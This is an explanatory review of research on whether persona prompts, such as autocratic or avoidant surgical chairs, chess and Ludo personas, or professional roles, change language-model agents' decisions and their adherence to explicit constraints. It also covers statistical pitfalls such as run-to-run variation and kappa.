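# Do language model agents with different personas make different decisions under the same constraints?

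## What is a persona-conditioned agent, and what would count as a systematic difference?

A persona-conditioned agent is a language model that carries out a task after being given text that assigns it an identity or temperament, such as a cautious surgeon, an industrialist or a sceptical analyst. Developers write such text for chatbots, simulated negotiations and panels of agents that discuss a medical case, usually assuming that the persona will affect what the agent does. Two agents can run on the same model and differ only in that text. If they choose differently on the same case, with the same rules and options, the text is the obvious explanation, but chance or an unintended difference elsewhere in their prompts could also be the cause.

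### Agents, system prompts and chance

A language model becomes an agent when software treats some of the text it produces as actions, carries them out, and feeds the results back for the next step. The actions might include opening a document, running code or picking an option from a menu. Developers put their standing instructions in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's first message. Anthropic describes it in its developer reference as a way of providing context and instructions, such as a goal or a role. The persona prompt is the part of the system prompt that tells the model who it is or how it is disposed to act. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, over 90% of which contained role or identity instructions.

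The same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides each score by the temperature before the conversion, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens' scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring token is 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which should remove all randomness.

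In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Horace He, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traced the difference to the load on the server. The number of requests processed together changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. For an agent, the consequences can be larger than a change of wording, since a different choice at the second step may leave it working from a different document for the rest of the task.

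Researchers also cannot always turn the temperature down. Anthropic's interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, according to Real Python, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, shows a similar error from a GPT-5 model. Researchers can instead run the same model with the same prompt on the same task several times and measure how much the results vary. Any claimed difference between personas has to be larger than this run-to-run variation.

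### Five kinds of persona text

The shortest persona prompts give an occupational role, meaning a job or field of expertise. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends setting a role and gives a one-sentence example for a coding assistant that specialises in Python. A job title also implies a subject matter, which can make it hard to tell what the role itself contributes. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues give the example of a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who could answer many questions alike but hold different professional stances.

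A trait description covers dispositions and motives without naming any action in the task. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, wrote ten trait descriptions of about 80 words each, including a methodical persona and a quick, intuitive one. A demographic profile gives facts about a person, such as a name, an age or a level of schooling. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, gave models twelve names, from Alexander to Yumi, and separately a range of education levels. A stated belief is an opinion on the subject of the task. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a paragraph for or against tougher immigration laws, then had them analyse survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state.

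Rules of conduct are different because they tell the agent which actions to take or avoid. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a surgical department and instructed an "autocratic" chair to rule quickly and to reject junior colleagues' objections. If a prompt orders an agent to involve the patient's family, and the experimenter then counts how often it does so, a high count shows that the model obeyed. That is worth knowing, since models do not obey every instruction, but it is weak evidence that the model is acting on a picture of a certain sort of surgeon. Anthropic's guide supplies system-prompt text that makes Claude act by default, and other text that makes it hold back until a user asks. Two agents with those instructions would look like a bold colleague and a cautious one, though neither was given a persona.

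A persona's rules can also affect decisions they do not mention, so the test only partly measures instruction following. To separate the two effects, Bai and colleagues write each persona once as rules and once as traits, and the trait version does not mention treatment, tests or the family. Any differences that remain with the trait version cannot come from following instructions about those things.

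These boundaries are not always clear in practice. One of Wang and colleagues' personas prefers to learn through conversation, and talking is one of the four actions the agent can choose. That makes the phrase a behavioural anchor (wording that points at an available action) and nearly a rule. The belief prompts of Miao and colleagues also tell the agent to approach the analysis from its stated perspective and to trust its own judgment about which findings are most credible. Since the experiment measures which finding the agent reports, some of the effect may come from the agent following those instructions rather than from its belief.

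### What "identical constraints" requires

A task constraint is a limit, rule or requirement that the task places equally on every agent. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses "constraint" more broadly, to include personas as well as output format and urgency. Under that definition, two agents with different personas could never face identical constraints, so the comparison requires the narrower one.

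The agents need the same evidence, options, limits and reporting rules. Miao and colleagues gave every agent one dataset, one question and a budget of ten rounds of ten statistical models each. Every agent had to report its result in the same unit and name one of its hundred models as the final finding. Wang and colleagues gave all agents four types of action and a cap on turns, let them open each source once per stage, and cleared their memory between stages so that an early advantage could not compound. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) adds the same program-checkable requirements to prompts with and without a persona, in sentences that never mention the role.

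"The same evidence" can mean that agents have access to the same documents or that they have read the same text. In an investigation game, every agent can open the same documents, but each chooses which to open, so after a few steps they know different things. Their final answers may then differ because they searched differently or because they weighed the evidence differently. Bai and colleagues rule out the first cause by generating the case reports once and replaying them word for word to every chair.

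Persona text most often breaks the equality between agents by adding goals, information or decision rules. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents play an environmental policy game. The industrialist's persona prompt includes a goal ("You prefer profitability and flexibility") and a forecast that repeated scandals could bring harsh regulation. The agent without a persona is told that it is a player in a strategic game and should choose based on the payoff information. Removing the persona therefore takes away a character, a goal and a forecast, and adds an instruction about how to decide. Any of these changes could affect the result. Similarly, a hypothetical "cautious surgeon who operates only if the risk of complications is below 2%" has a decision rule that the other surgeons lack.

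Goals seem to be what makes someone an industrialist, so a persona without them would be superficial. But if the personas include different goals, the finding is that agents with different goals choose differently, which is much less surprising than a difference between agents who share a goal and a set of facts.

The no-persona condition, the same task without the persona text, shows which way each persona moved the model's decisions. If we compared only two personas and found a gap, we couldn't tell whether one or both had changed them. Luz de Araujo and colleagues define this baseline formally as an "empty" persona, and they found studies without it when they reviewed earlier work. The baseline text also varies between studies. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues use the model's default prompt, while the neutral chair in the surgical department is told that it may run the meeting as it sees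 fit. In Miao and colleagues' study, both opinionated scientists are asked for rigour and best statistical judgment, but the neutral scientist is not. Comparing the two opinionated scientists therefore isolates the effect of belief better than comparing either with the neutral one.

### When a difference is systematic

A difference between personas is systematic if it exceeds run-to-run variation, has a predictable direction and recurs across cases. Differences can also arise by chance. Suppose an agent recommends surgery half the time in every case, whatever its persona. If it is run once under each of two personas, the two recommendations will differ in half of all cases. If it is run three times under each, the number of surgery recommendations will differ between the personas in 69% of cases.

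Chance has much more trouble imitating a shared direction. If ten cases show a difference and all ten go the way the researcher predicted, luck would produce that once in 1,024 attempts. The prediction has to come first, though. A study with ten personas and sixteen measures of behaviour, the size of the one by Wang and colleagues, contains 720 pairwise comparisons, and testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about 36 of them even if personas had no effect at all. (Wang and colleagues avoid this by testing personas as a single factor.)

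Repeated runs measure how much decisions vary within a case, but only additional cases can show that a difference between personas recurs. Bai and colleagues ran each rule-based persona three times on each of 20 cases, which gives little evidence about any one patient but more about whether the difference has the same direction across patients. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents per persona on each of four questions, which gives a precise estimate of the gap on those four but leaves more doubt about whether it would appear on other questions.

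Decisions can vary through bias, which is a shift in one direction relative to a stated baseline, or through noise, which is scatter among judgments that ought to agree. Bai and colleagues use the chair without a persona as the baseline and measure noise as the share of cases in which repeated runs do not all give the same ruling. A biased decision in this sense is not necessarily an error, because the baseline may itself be wrong.

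When a study reports only how often runs agree, a persona's lean toward one option can look like reliability. Suppose a persona pushes 90% of all rulings to one of two options. Three runs that drew their rulings at random in those proportions would still all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³). Chance-corrected agreement, often reported as kappa, removes the agreement that these lopsided frequencies would produce by chance.

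### What a variance share can hide

Several studies summarise the strength of a persona by its variance share, or eta squared, which is the fraction of the total variation in a measure that one factor accounts for. In this invented example, two personas each perform two tasks, and the measure is the share of actions spent reading documents.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Persona mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 50% | 20% | 35% |
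| Persona B | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Task mean | 45% | 15% | 30% |

The four cells lie 20, 10, 10 and 20 points from the overall mean of 30, and the squares of those distances add up to 1,000. The task means lie 15 points from 30, which across the four cells gives 4 × 15² = 900, so task accounts for 90% of the variation. The persona means lie 5 points from 30, which gives 4 × 5² = 100, or 10%. Persona A still reads 10 points more than B on both tasks, so the effect of persona is consistent. Its share of the variation is small only because the tasks differ so much.

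The persona's share also changes with the choice of tasks. If task 2 were replaced with one on which A reads 48% of the time and B 38%, the gap between the personas would still be 10 points, but the persona's share would jump from 10% to 96%. If instead A read 50% of the time on task 1 and 40% on task 2, and B did the reverse, they would differ by 10 points on each task, but the persona's own share would be zero. All the variation would come from the interaction, the part that depends on the combination of persona and task.

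Wang and colleagues average the three runs of each combination before they compute the variance shares, which removes much of the run-to-run scatter from the total. If personas contributed a variance of 1, single runs contributed a variance of 3, and nothing else varied, the persona's share would be 25% over single runs and 50% after averaging three. A variance share is therefore a poor guide to how predictable one run will be, and it should be reported with the size and direction of the difference.

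### Four questions that studies often merge

The narrowest question is whether decisions differ at all, and comparing personas with each other and with the no-persona condition can answer it. For some persona text, decisions should not differ, a property Luz de Araujo and colleagues call robustness. For example, a model should solve an algebra problem equally well whether or not it is given the name Gustavo.

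A persona can change an agent's decisions in a way its name doesn't suggest. For example, a "cautious surgeon" might operate more often than the baseline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues use the term "fidelity" for differences that match the persona. They measure it by ranking personas in the expected order, say by education, and correlating that with the order of their actual scores. A result of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means they are reversed.

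To judge whether the decisions are better, we need a correct answer to compare them with. Luz de Araujo and colleagues use 27 tasks that all have correct answers, and they require an expert persona to do at least as well as no persona. Bai and colleagues had no such standard for their surgical cases, because the treatment in a published report is one team's choice. They therefore do not score the chairs' decisions as right or wrong.

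Finally, only data from people who faced the same problem can show whether an agent matches real people in the role. Miao and colleagues had such data for their immigration question, from 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey. Most persona studies have no comparable data. An agent that plays a cautious surgeon by postponing nearly every operation would differ from the baseline in the direction the persona suggests, but it could still be a bad surgeon and unlike any real cautious surgeon.

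## Does an agent's persona change its decision when the evidence is held fixed?

In the most direct test so far, changing an agent's persona greatly changed its decisions. Bai and colleagues had a simulated surgical department discuss the same patients under chairs with different personas. The chair decided to operate immediately in 93% of runs with one persona and 2% with another, although the case reports were identical word for word.

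### One patient, four chairs

Unlike a human department, a simulated one can discuss the same patient for the first time under four different heads, with everything else unchanged. The 20 patients came from published reports of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a disease in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord and makes walking and fine hand movements harder. A language model deleted the treatment decision and everything after it from each record, and a program checked that the model had not rewritten anything. The shortened records were typically about 220 words long.

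Seven agents take part. A resident presents the history and a radiologist presents the imaging. A neurologist lists red flags, which are findings that might point to another disease or call for a different plan. An anaesthetist assesses the risks of anaesthesia, and a rehabilitation physician argues for treatment without surgery. The researchers generated these five statements once per case and reused them in all 360 runs. The deputy chair then sets out options, objections and questions, the rehabilitation physician replies, and the chair decides. It can choose to operate now, order more tests first, treat without surgery or postpone, and it can ask for one more round if it is undecided.

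Only the prompts of the chair and the deputy varied. In the version written as rules of conduct, a consultative chair must ask at least two junior colleagues for an opinion and revise its plan when an objection has merit. An autocratic chair must rule quickly, keep its plan short and never retract its first judgment. An avoidant chair must magnify any risk its colleagues raise, look for further evidence and shift the decision onto the family. Each of these chairs, and a chair without a persona, ruled on every case three times, giving 60 rulings per chair.

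| Chair (rules version) | Operate now | More tests first | Surgery still intended | Operating now, difference from no persona in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 42% | 100% | |
| Consultative | 52% | 48% | 100% | −5 (−20 to 12) |
| Autocratic | 93% | 7% | 100% | +37 (23 to 50) |
| Avoidant | 2% | 95% | 88% | −55 (−70 to −40) |

The intervals come from resampling the 20 cases, so they mostly reflect how much the results depend on which patients were sampled. The intervals for the autocratic and avoidant effects exclude zero by a wide margin.

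The effects are also consistent across cases. Without a persona, the chair operated in all three runs of seven cases. An autocratic chair could operate more often in the other 13, and it did so in all of them. An avoidant chair could operate less often in 17 cases and did so in all 17. If the direction were a coin flip, even the 13 would come out that way only once in 8,192 attempts. The researchers fixed their analysis plan after the first of the three rounds of runs, so they had seen some data when they wrote down the predicted directions. This is a small reservation, because the directions are the obvious ones and effects this large don't depend on that choice.

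The consultative persona had no detectable effect on how often the decision was to operate now, which rose in five cases and fell in nine. The deputy raised more objections when the chair had this persona, 6.2 per run compared with 3.4 without a persona. The design of the meeting may partly explain the lack of a detectable effect on the decision. In one run, the chair asked the resident and the radiologist for their opinions, as its rules required, but neither answered because those agents speak only at the start.

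### Whether to operate, or when

Almost every chair still intended to operate eventually. The autocratic chair mostly skipped the tests that the others wanted before surgery. It ordered 0.7 tests per run, compared with 2.8 for the chair without a persona and 5.1 for the avoidant chair. Bai and colleagues conclude that the personas mainly changed the timing of surgery.

This is a fair reading of the autocratic result, but there are two reasons for caution. The chairs had little room to disagree about whether to operate, since 19 of the 20 real patients eventually had surgery and the chair without a persona intended surgery in all of its rulings. The measure is also broad, counting a ruling as intending surgery if the chair operates now, judges surgery to be medically warranted, or records that the tests would lead to surgery. For example, one consultative ruling was to take new scans, operate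 if they showed certain problems, and otherwise try treatment without surgery. It counted as intending surgery because the chair had entered surgery as the expected outcome.

The avoidant chair judged surgery to be warranted in 53% of its rulings, compared with 93% without a persona, so the persona seems to have changed its assessment of the patients' condition as well as its timing.

The avoidant chair's prompt told it to prefer the non-operative option unless the patient or family insisted, yet it chose treatment without surgery in only 2 of 60 runs. It nearly always ordered more tests. This doesn't clearly violate its instructions, because another rule told it to seek further evidence, such as an extra scan. When the two rules conflicted, the chair nearly always followed the one that postponed the choice.

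### What is left when the rules are removed

The trait-based version tests how much of this comes from following instructions. Its prompts avoid 19 banned words, including "surgery", "test", "family", "delay" and "objection". They describe the autocratic chair as having a strong need for closure and self-esteem that depends on being the authority who is right. They describe the avoidant chair as anxious and inclined to think first about who will be held responsible if things go wrong. Each trait-based chair ran twice per case.

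| Behaviour | No persona | Rules | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic chair operates now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic chair leaves red flags unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic chair's plan has a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant chair operates now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant chair's tests per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Avoidant chair involves the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

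On the decision to operate now, traits alone moved the autocratic chair 21 points above the chair without a persona (95% interval 11 to 32) and the avoidant chair 42 points below it (26 to 57). These shifts are 57% and 76% as large as the effects of the rules, which were 37 and 55 points. Because the traits included no instruction about treatment, this is good evidence that the model was doing more than following instructions.

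Some trait sentences still come close to instructions. For example, the avoidant chair reads that it tends to freeze when a situation demands a bold call from one person. That sentence contains no banned word, but a chair that took it literally would put off operating, so the sentence may work partly as a behavioural anchor.

The behaviours that disappeared are harder to explain. Bai and colleagues note that ignoring red flags, leaving a plan without a fallback and handing the decision to the family would each breach a norm of clinical practice, and suggest that alignment training may suppress such behaviour. A simpler possible explanation is that the trait descriptions did not include these behaviours. This seems plausible for the missing fallback plan, because the autocratic description does not mention how detailed a plan should be.

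It works less well for the other two personas, whose descriptions did include cues for the expected behaviour. The autocratic chair is described as inclined to stop weighing evidence once it has formed a view, but the share of red flags left unaddressed didn't change. The avoidant chair is described as spreading responsibility "across as many people as possible", yet it involved the family in only 3 of 40 runs and addressed slightly fewer colleagues by name than the chair without a persona. Whatever the cause, the chair still behaves this way when the prompt directly orders it to. The researchers propose repeating the test on models with less alignment training, which would be the natural way to check their explanation.

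The red-flag figures need some caution because a language model coded them. A second model agreed with it on 91% of a sample of flags, but no clinician checked the codes. The figures also cover every flag the neurologist raised. For the flags that could change the decision, which the program gave the chair in a separate list, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant. Only nine cases had such flags. The autocratic chair in the rules version acted on 76% of these flags, compared with 96% for the chair without a persona.

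### Why more agreement need not mean more reliability

All three runs of the chair agreed in 10 of the 20 cases without a persona, 17 with the autocratic persona and 18 with the avoidant one. Some clinical systems treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign that an answer is reliable, and by that standard both personas were an improvement.

But both personas push nearly all rulings to one option, which produces agreement by luck alone. If the autocratic chair ignored the patient and drew each ruling at random, with a 93.3% chance of operating and a 6.7% chance of ordering tests, three runs would be unanimous this often:

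0.933³ + 0.067³ ≈ 0.812 + 0.0003 ≈ 81%

By chance alone, the autocratic chair would be unanimous in about 16.3 of the 20 cases, and it was unanimous in 17. The same calculation for the avoidant chair gives 86%, or about 17 cases, and it was unanimous in 18. The chair without a persona split its decisions much more evenly, so chance would produce unanimity in only about 25% of cases, or 5 of the 20, but it was unanimous in 10. It was therefore unanimous less often than the autocratic and avoidant chairs, but exceeded chance by much more.

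Fleiss' kappa measures how often pairs of runs agree, corrected for chance. It is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the autocratic chair, all three pairs of runs match in 17 of the 20 cases, and one of the three pairs matches in each of the others, so observed agreement is (17 + 3 × ⅓) / 20 = 0.90. Expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares of the two decisions, 0.933² + 0.067² ≈ 0.876. Kappa is then 0.024 / 0.124, or about 0.20. The chair without a persona has a higher kappa, 0.31, despite a lower observed agreement of 0.65, because its expected agreement is only about 0.50.

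Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree if one answer dominates, so the autocratic chair's kappa doesn't show that it is less reliable. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this problem as a paradox of the measure. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example in which two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Nearly all the dogs passed, and the two-rater version of kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half the dogs passed, with the vets still agreeing on 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

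The autocratic chair has the same problem. Its kappa depends on just four rulings not to operate, and its 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.48, compared with 0.02 to 0.58 for the chair without a persona. The data show no gain in reliability, but with intervals this wide they can't rule one out.

All four of those rulings fell on the three patients for whom the chair without a persona never operated. If the four were spread randomly over the 60 runs, this would happen about once in 3,900 attempts. So the autocratic chair was still responding to the cases. The persona seems to have lowered the threshold for operating without changing the order of the patients much, which is consistent with it reducing noise but adding bias.

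Case C7 in the study illustrates the difference between agreement and reliability. The patient was a 75-year-old man whose walking and balance had been getting worse for two years. He also had urinary incontinence and mild cognitive decline. His neck scans showed compression of the spinal cord, but his brain scan was consistent with normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that can cause all of these symptoms. A trial drainage of fluid from his spine had not clearly helped.

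Without a persona, the chair reached three different conclusions in three runs: surgery, treatment without surgery, and more tests. The autocratic chair decided on the same neck operation all three times, and the consultative chair ordered more tests all three times. Both were perfectly consistent, and they contradicted each other about what to do next. Consistency alone can't tell us which to believe. None of the three autocratic rulings mentioned the hydrocephalus. (The neurologist had graded it as a condition that could coexist with the surgical decision, so it was in the transcript but not on the list handed to the chair.)

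The real patient did have the neck operation first. Richter, Naylor and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Reasoning*, report that his walking kept getting worse over the following year. A second trial drainage then cut his ten-metre walking time from 31 to 16 seconds. Surgeons implanted a shunt to drain the fluid permanently, and three months later he no longer used a walker.

The case shows that three identical rulings can all leave out the same important diagnosis. A user who saw only the unanimous verdict would have had no hint of that diagnosis, whereas the three conflicting rulings would at least have signalled that the case was hard. The autocratic chair may still have been right to operate. The human team made the same choice, and Richter and colleagues argue that compression in the neck can mask the benefit of draining fluid, so the patient may have needed both procedures.

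### Limits of the surgical experiment

The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the effects reflect both changes. The prompt told the deputy to soften its disagreement with an autocratic chair, and its objections fell from 3.4 per run to 1.0. A chair that hears fewer objections might operate more often whatever its own persona. But the same prompt also told the deputy to propose the safest and most conservative option it could defend, which should have made the chair operate less often. In the trait version, the deputy read only a description of the chair's character and still raised 3.0 objections per run, and the autocratic chair still operated more. The deputy therefore seems unlikely to account for most of the effect, but only an experiment that varies the chair's prompt alone could show how much the deputy contributes.

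Twenty short texts are a weak basis for conclusions about medicine. No agent saw a scan, and even the radiologist worked from the written description. The models may have been trained on the published reports. Eleven of the shortened records still contained words related to the decision, but these referred to past history or tests already done. Excluding those eleven cases left effects of +33 and −56 points.

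Most of the evidence comes from one decision model, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro. When the researchers used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra for the chair and deputy roles on ten of the cases, with one run each, the autocratic effect was +30 points and the avoidant effect was −50 points. Both effects were in the same direction as with DeepSeek's model, but ten single runs give little information about their size.

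The researchers did not grade the rulings. Comparing them with the real treatment would not have helped much, because 17 of the 20 patients had surgery without delay, and a chair that always chose that option would score 85%. Surgeons also disagree about such patients, which makes it hard to define a single correct answer.

These personas describe how a chair exercises authority, and a job title alone may affect decisions much less. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure in GPT-5*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) had the model choose treatments for 100 cancer cases in the roles of a surgeon, a medical oncologist and a radiation oncologist. It chose the same treatment in all three roles for 72 of the cases.

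### Chess moves and the missing comparison

Board games allow the same kind of test with far more decisions, because a researcher can give every persona the same position. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?*, a 2026 study, did this with 199 chess positions and four prompts: neutral, aggressive, defensive, and a beginner who counts material (the value of the pieces). Each prompt came with the position and a list of legal moves. Presenting positions one at a time keeps the evidence the same for every persona, whereas in a full game one early difference would change every later position.

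The aggressive persona chose the same move as the neutral prompt in 26% of positions, the defensive persona in 17% and the materialist in 29.5%. These low rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs of the neutral prompt would match. If the neutral prompt picked among four good moves with equal probability, two runs would match only 25% of the time (4 × 0.25²), and the aggressive persona's 26% would not be evidence of an effect. The study made 800 calls, about one per position for each prompt, so it has no second set of neutral moves to compare with the first.

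We calculated match rates from the case-by-case surgical rulings that Bai and colleagues published. Two runs of the chair without a persona give the same ruling on the same patient 65% of the time. A run of the autocratic chair matches a run of the chair without a persona 63% of the time, even though the autocratic chair chooses to operate far more often. The rates are close because the chair without a persona often disagrees with itself, and it agrees with a chair that nearly always operates about as often as it agrees with itself. A low match rate can therefore occur without a persona effect, and a rate close to the 65% baseline doesn't rule out a large one.

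Some evidence in the chess figures avoids this problem. If none of the personas had any effect, they would all match the neutral prompt's moves at about the same rate, whatever that rate was. The defensive persona matched them in about 34 positions and the materialist in about 59, a gap of roughly three standard errors. At least one of these two personas must have changed the choice of moves, though we can't tell from this by how much.

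The study concludes that behaviour did not always fit the named role. The aggressive persona scored highest on the study's measure of attacking play, but its moves were less accurate than the neutral prompt's when compared with those of a simple chess program. The defensive persona stood out mainly for the quality of its moves, which is not evidence of a defensive style. Of its moves, 98.5% were legal and 70.5% were rated "Best" or "Good", the strongest result of the four prompts.

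*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) found clearer mismatches in the dice game Ludo. It tested six models on 480 board positions, with and without a persona, at temperature 0, which removes most of the run-to-run variation that makes the chess result harder to interpret. In 40 of the positions, the player could either capture an opponent's piece or move to a safe square. Without a persona, 66% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's legal moves in these positions were captures. That share rose to 88% with a "safe" persona, which told the model to put safe squares ahead of aggressive play, and to 84% with the aggressive persona.

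The aggressive persona shifted Qwen-Plus's choices in opposite directions depending on the alternative to capturing. It raised captures from 20% to 93% when the alternative was bringing a piece home, but lowered them from 42% to 15% when the alternative was a safe square. Jain and Kumar give no confidence intervals, but changes this large in around 40 positions are hard to attribute to chance.

These models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and they had to work out the legal moves from lists of numbered squares in the prompt. A model that misjudges which squares are safe could try to follow a cautious persona and still make reckless moves. The results can't distinguish that mistake from a failure to adopt the persona.

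## Does a persona change how an agent reads and obeys the constraints?

A persona can change what an agent prefers, and it may also change how the agent treats the task's constraints. Suppose every surgeon on a ward has to write a plan of at most 100 words, operate only when the risk is acceptable, avoid delay and complete all the safety checks. A surgeon who writes 150 words breaks an explicit constraint. Two surgeons who accept different levels of risk interpret a vague constraint differently. If the safety checks would take a week, each surgeon also has to decide whether completing them matters more than avoiding delay, and one may operate while the other waits.

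These differences need separate tests because they have different solutions. A precise definition of acceptable risk could make two surgeons more consistent, but it wouldn't fix a plan that is 50 words too long.

### Breaking explicit constraints

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji and colleagues tested whether a role makes a model break explicit constraints. They searched logs of real chatbot conversations for requests in which the user gave the model a role, such as cardiologist or analyst, and then a substantial task. They wrote each request in two versions, with and without the role, and discarded tasks that depended on the role. Their main analysis covers about 1,340 pairs.

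Both versions of a request included the same one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a word count, a banned word, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. A response passed only if it met all of them. The last two columns of this table show changes on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Passed without role | Passed with role | Change in points | Expert depth | Procedural completeness |
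|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | −24.5 | +0.99 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | −27.0 | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | −27.1 | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | −28.9 | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | −20.1 | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −17.0 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | −29.3 | +0.53 | +0.19 |
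| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | −30.1 | +0.05 | +0.19 |

All eight models' pass rates were 17 to 30 points lower when the request included a role. The models that did best without a role generally dropped the most, so the scores with a role were all between 52% and 60%. Perhaps some requests become hard for any model once they contain a role, but averages can't show whether the same requests failed for every model.

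The gains varied more across models. A language model graded answers on expert depth (attention to trade-offs and unusual cases) and procedural completeness (whether a plan, table or piece of code was complete enough to use). Both scores rose clearly in the Qwen models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, depth stayed the same and completeness fell. Llama 3.3 had the largest loss in constraint-following, and its gain in depth was too small to distinguish from chance. Deeper answers therefore can't fully explain the broken constraints, because these last two models broke more constraints without giving noticeably deeper answers.

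Three people graded 100 of the pairs without knowing which response had the role. Their grades agreed with the grading model's about as well as they agreed with each other's. Both qualities also improved when judges from three other model families scored a sample of Qwen responses, although the gain in depth was only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The constraint scores don't depend on any of these judgments because a program computed them.

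In one pair of prompts that differed only in the words "as a data scientist", the grade for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 when those words were included. The user asked for a framework, with Python examples, to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The response had to be exactly eight sentences long and end with a set phrase. The model described a generic prediction pipeline when it had no role. As a data scientist, it chose one method to deal with the small number of sepsis cases in the data and another to explain to clinicians why the system had flagged a patient. It also warned that giving a lot of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, could cause swelling in an injured brain.

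We would expect the warning about fluids from a doctor more than from a data scientist. The role seems to have made the response more thorough across the whole task, not just in the areas its name suggests. Ji and colleagues don't report whether either response kept to eight sentences, but the extra material would have made that harder.

In another pair, a user asked for a search pattern that would find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, and banned commas "in your response". Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and passed. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a note, which together contained four commas. In the note, the model said that the pattern had no commas, as instructed, so it had evidently noticed the ban but applied it only to the pattern. The program was right to count a violation, because the ban covered the whole response. An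 agent can therefore break an explicit constraint by reading it too narrowly.

Compliance dropped most for constraints on content, including required words, banned words, length and the closing phrase. Titles and section labels held up better. Ji and colleagues suggest that the explanations a role encourages compete with constraints that the model has to satisfy throughout the text. This fits banned words well, but a closing phrase affects only the last line, so competition is probably not the full explanation. Roles also made responses longer, which gives a model more chances to break a rule, but the estimated effect barely changed when the researchers adjusted for length.

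*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) also found a loss, but with fictional characters. Seven models played eight characters, including the computer HAL 9000, under constraints such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. In conversations of over 100 rounds, the models were less accurate in character than without a persona in most rounds. This is less surprising than the result for professional roles, because a character's way of talking can easily clash with rules about wording.

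### What a placebo sentence would rule out

Ji and colleagues appended the same constraint sentences to each request with and without the role, so differences in the constraints' wording or placement can't explain their result for professional roles. They also removed combinations of constraints that contradicted each other, such as all capitals with all lower case. However, they don't describe a third version with a neutral phrase in place of the role, so some of the effect could come from adding any words at all.

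Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, included such a control when they tested whether it helps to tell coding agents about a limit on the tokens they can use. Under the same limit, one group of agents read a sentence that stated it, another read no extra sentence, and a third read a placebo, a neutral sentence of similar length saying that the task was one item in a batch of automated evaluations.

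The agents fixed the program in 53.5% of runs with no extra sentence, 57.9% with the budget sentence and 60.7% with the placebo. The budget information brought no benefit over the placebo, though without the placebo for comparison it would have appeared to raise the rate by 4.4 points.

For the sepsis task, a placebo such as "as part of this project" could replace "as a data scientist". If constraint-following fell just as far with the placebo, the role would not be responsible. A useful second control would be an irrelevant role, such as a violinist, to separate the effect of relevant expertise from the effect of having any role.

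Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo sentence, and they note that its mention of an evaluation may itself have affected the agents. Testing several neutral phrases would be better. Still, a few neutral words are unlikely to have caused a drop of 17 to 30 points in eight models. The role itself probably accounts for much of the effect, but the study doesn't show how much.

### Filling in vague constraints

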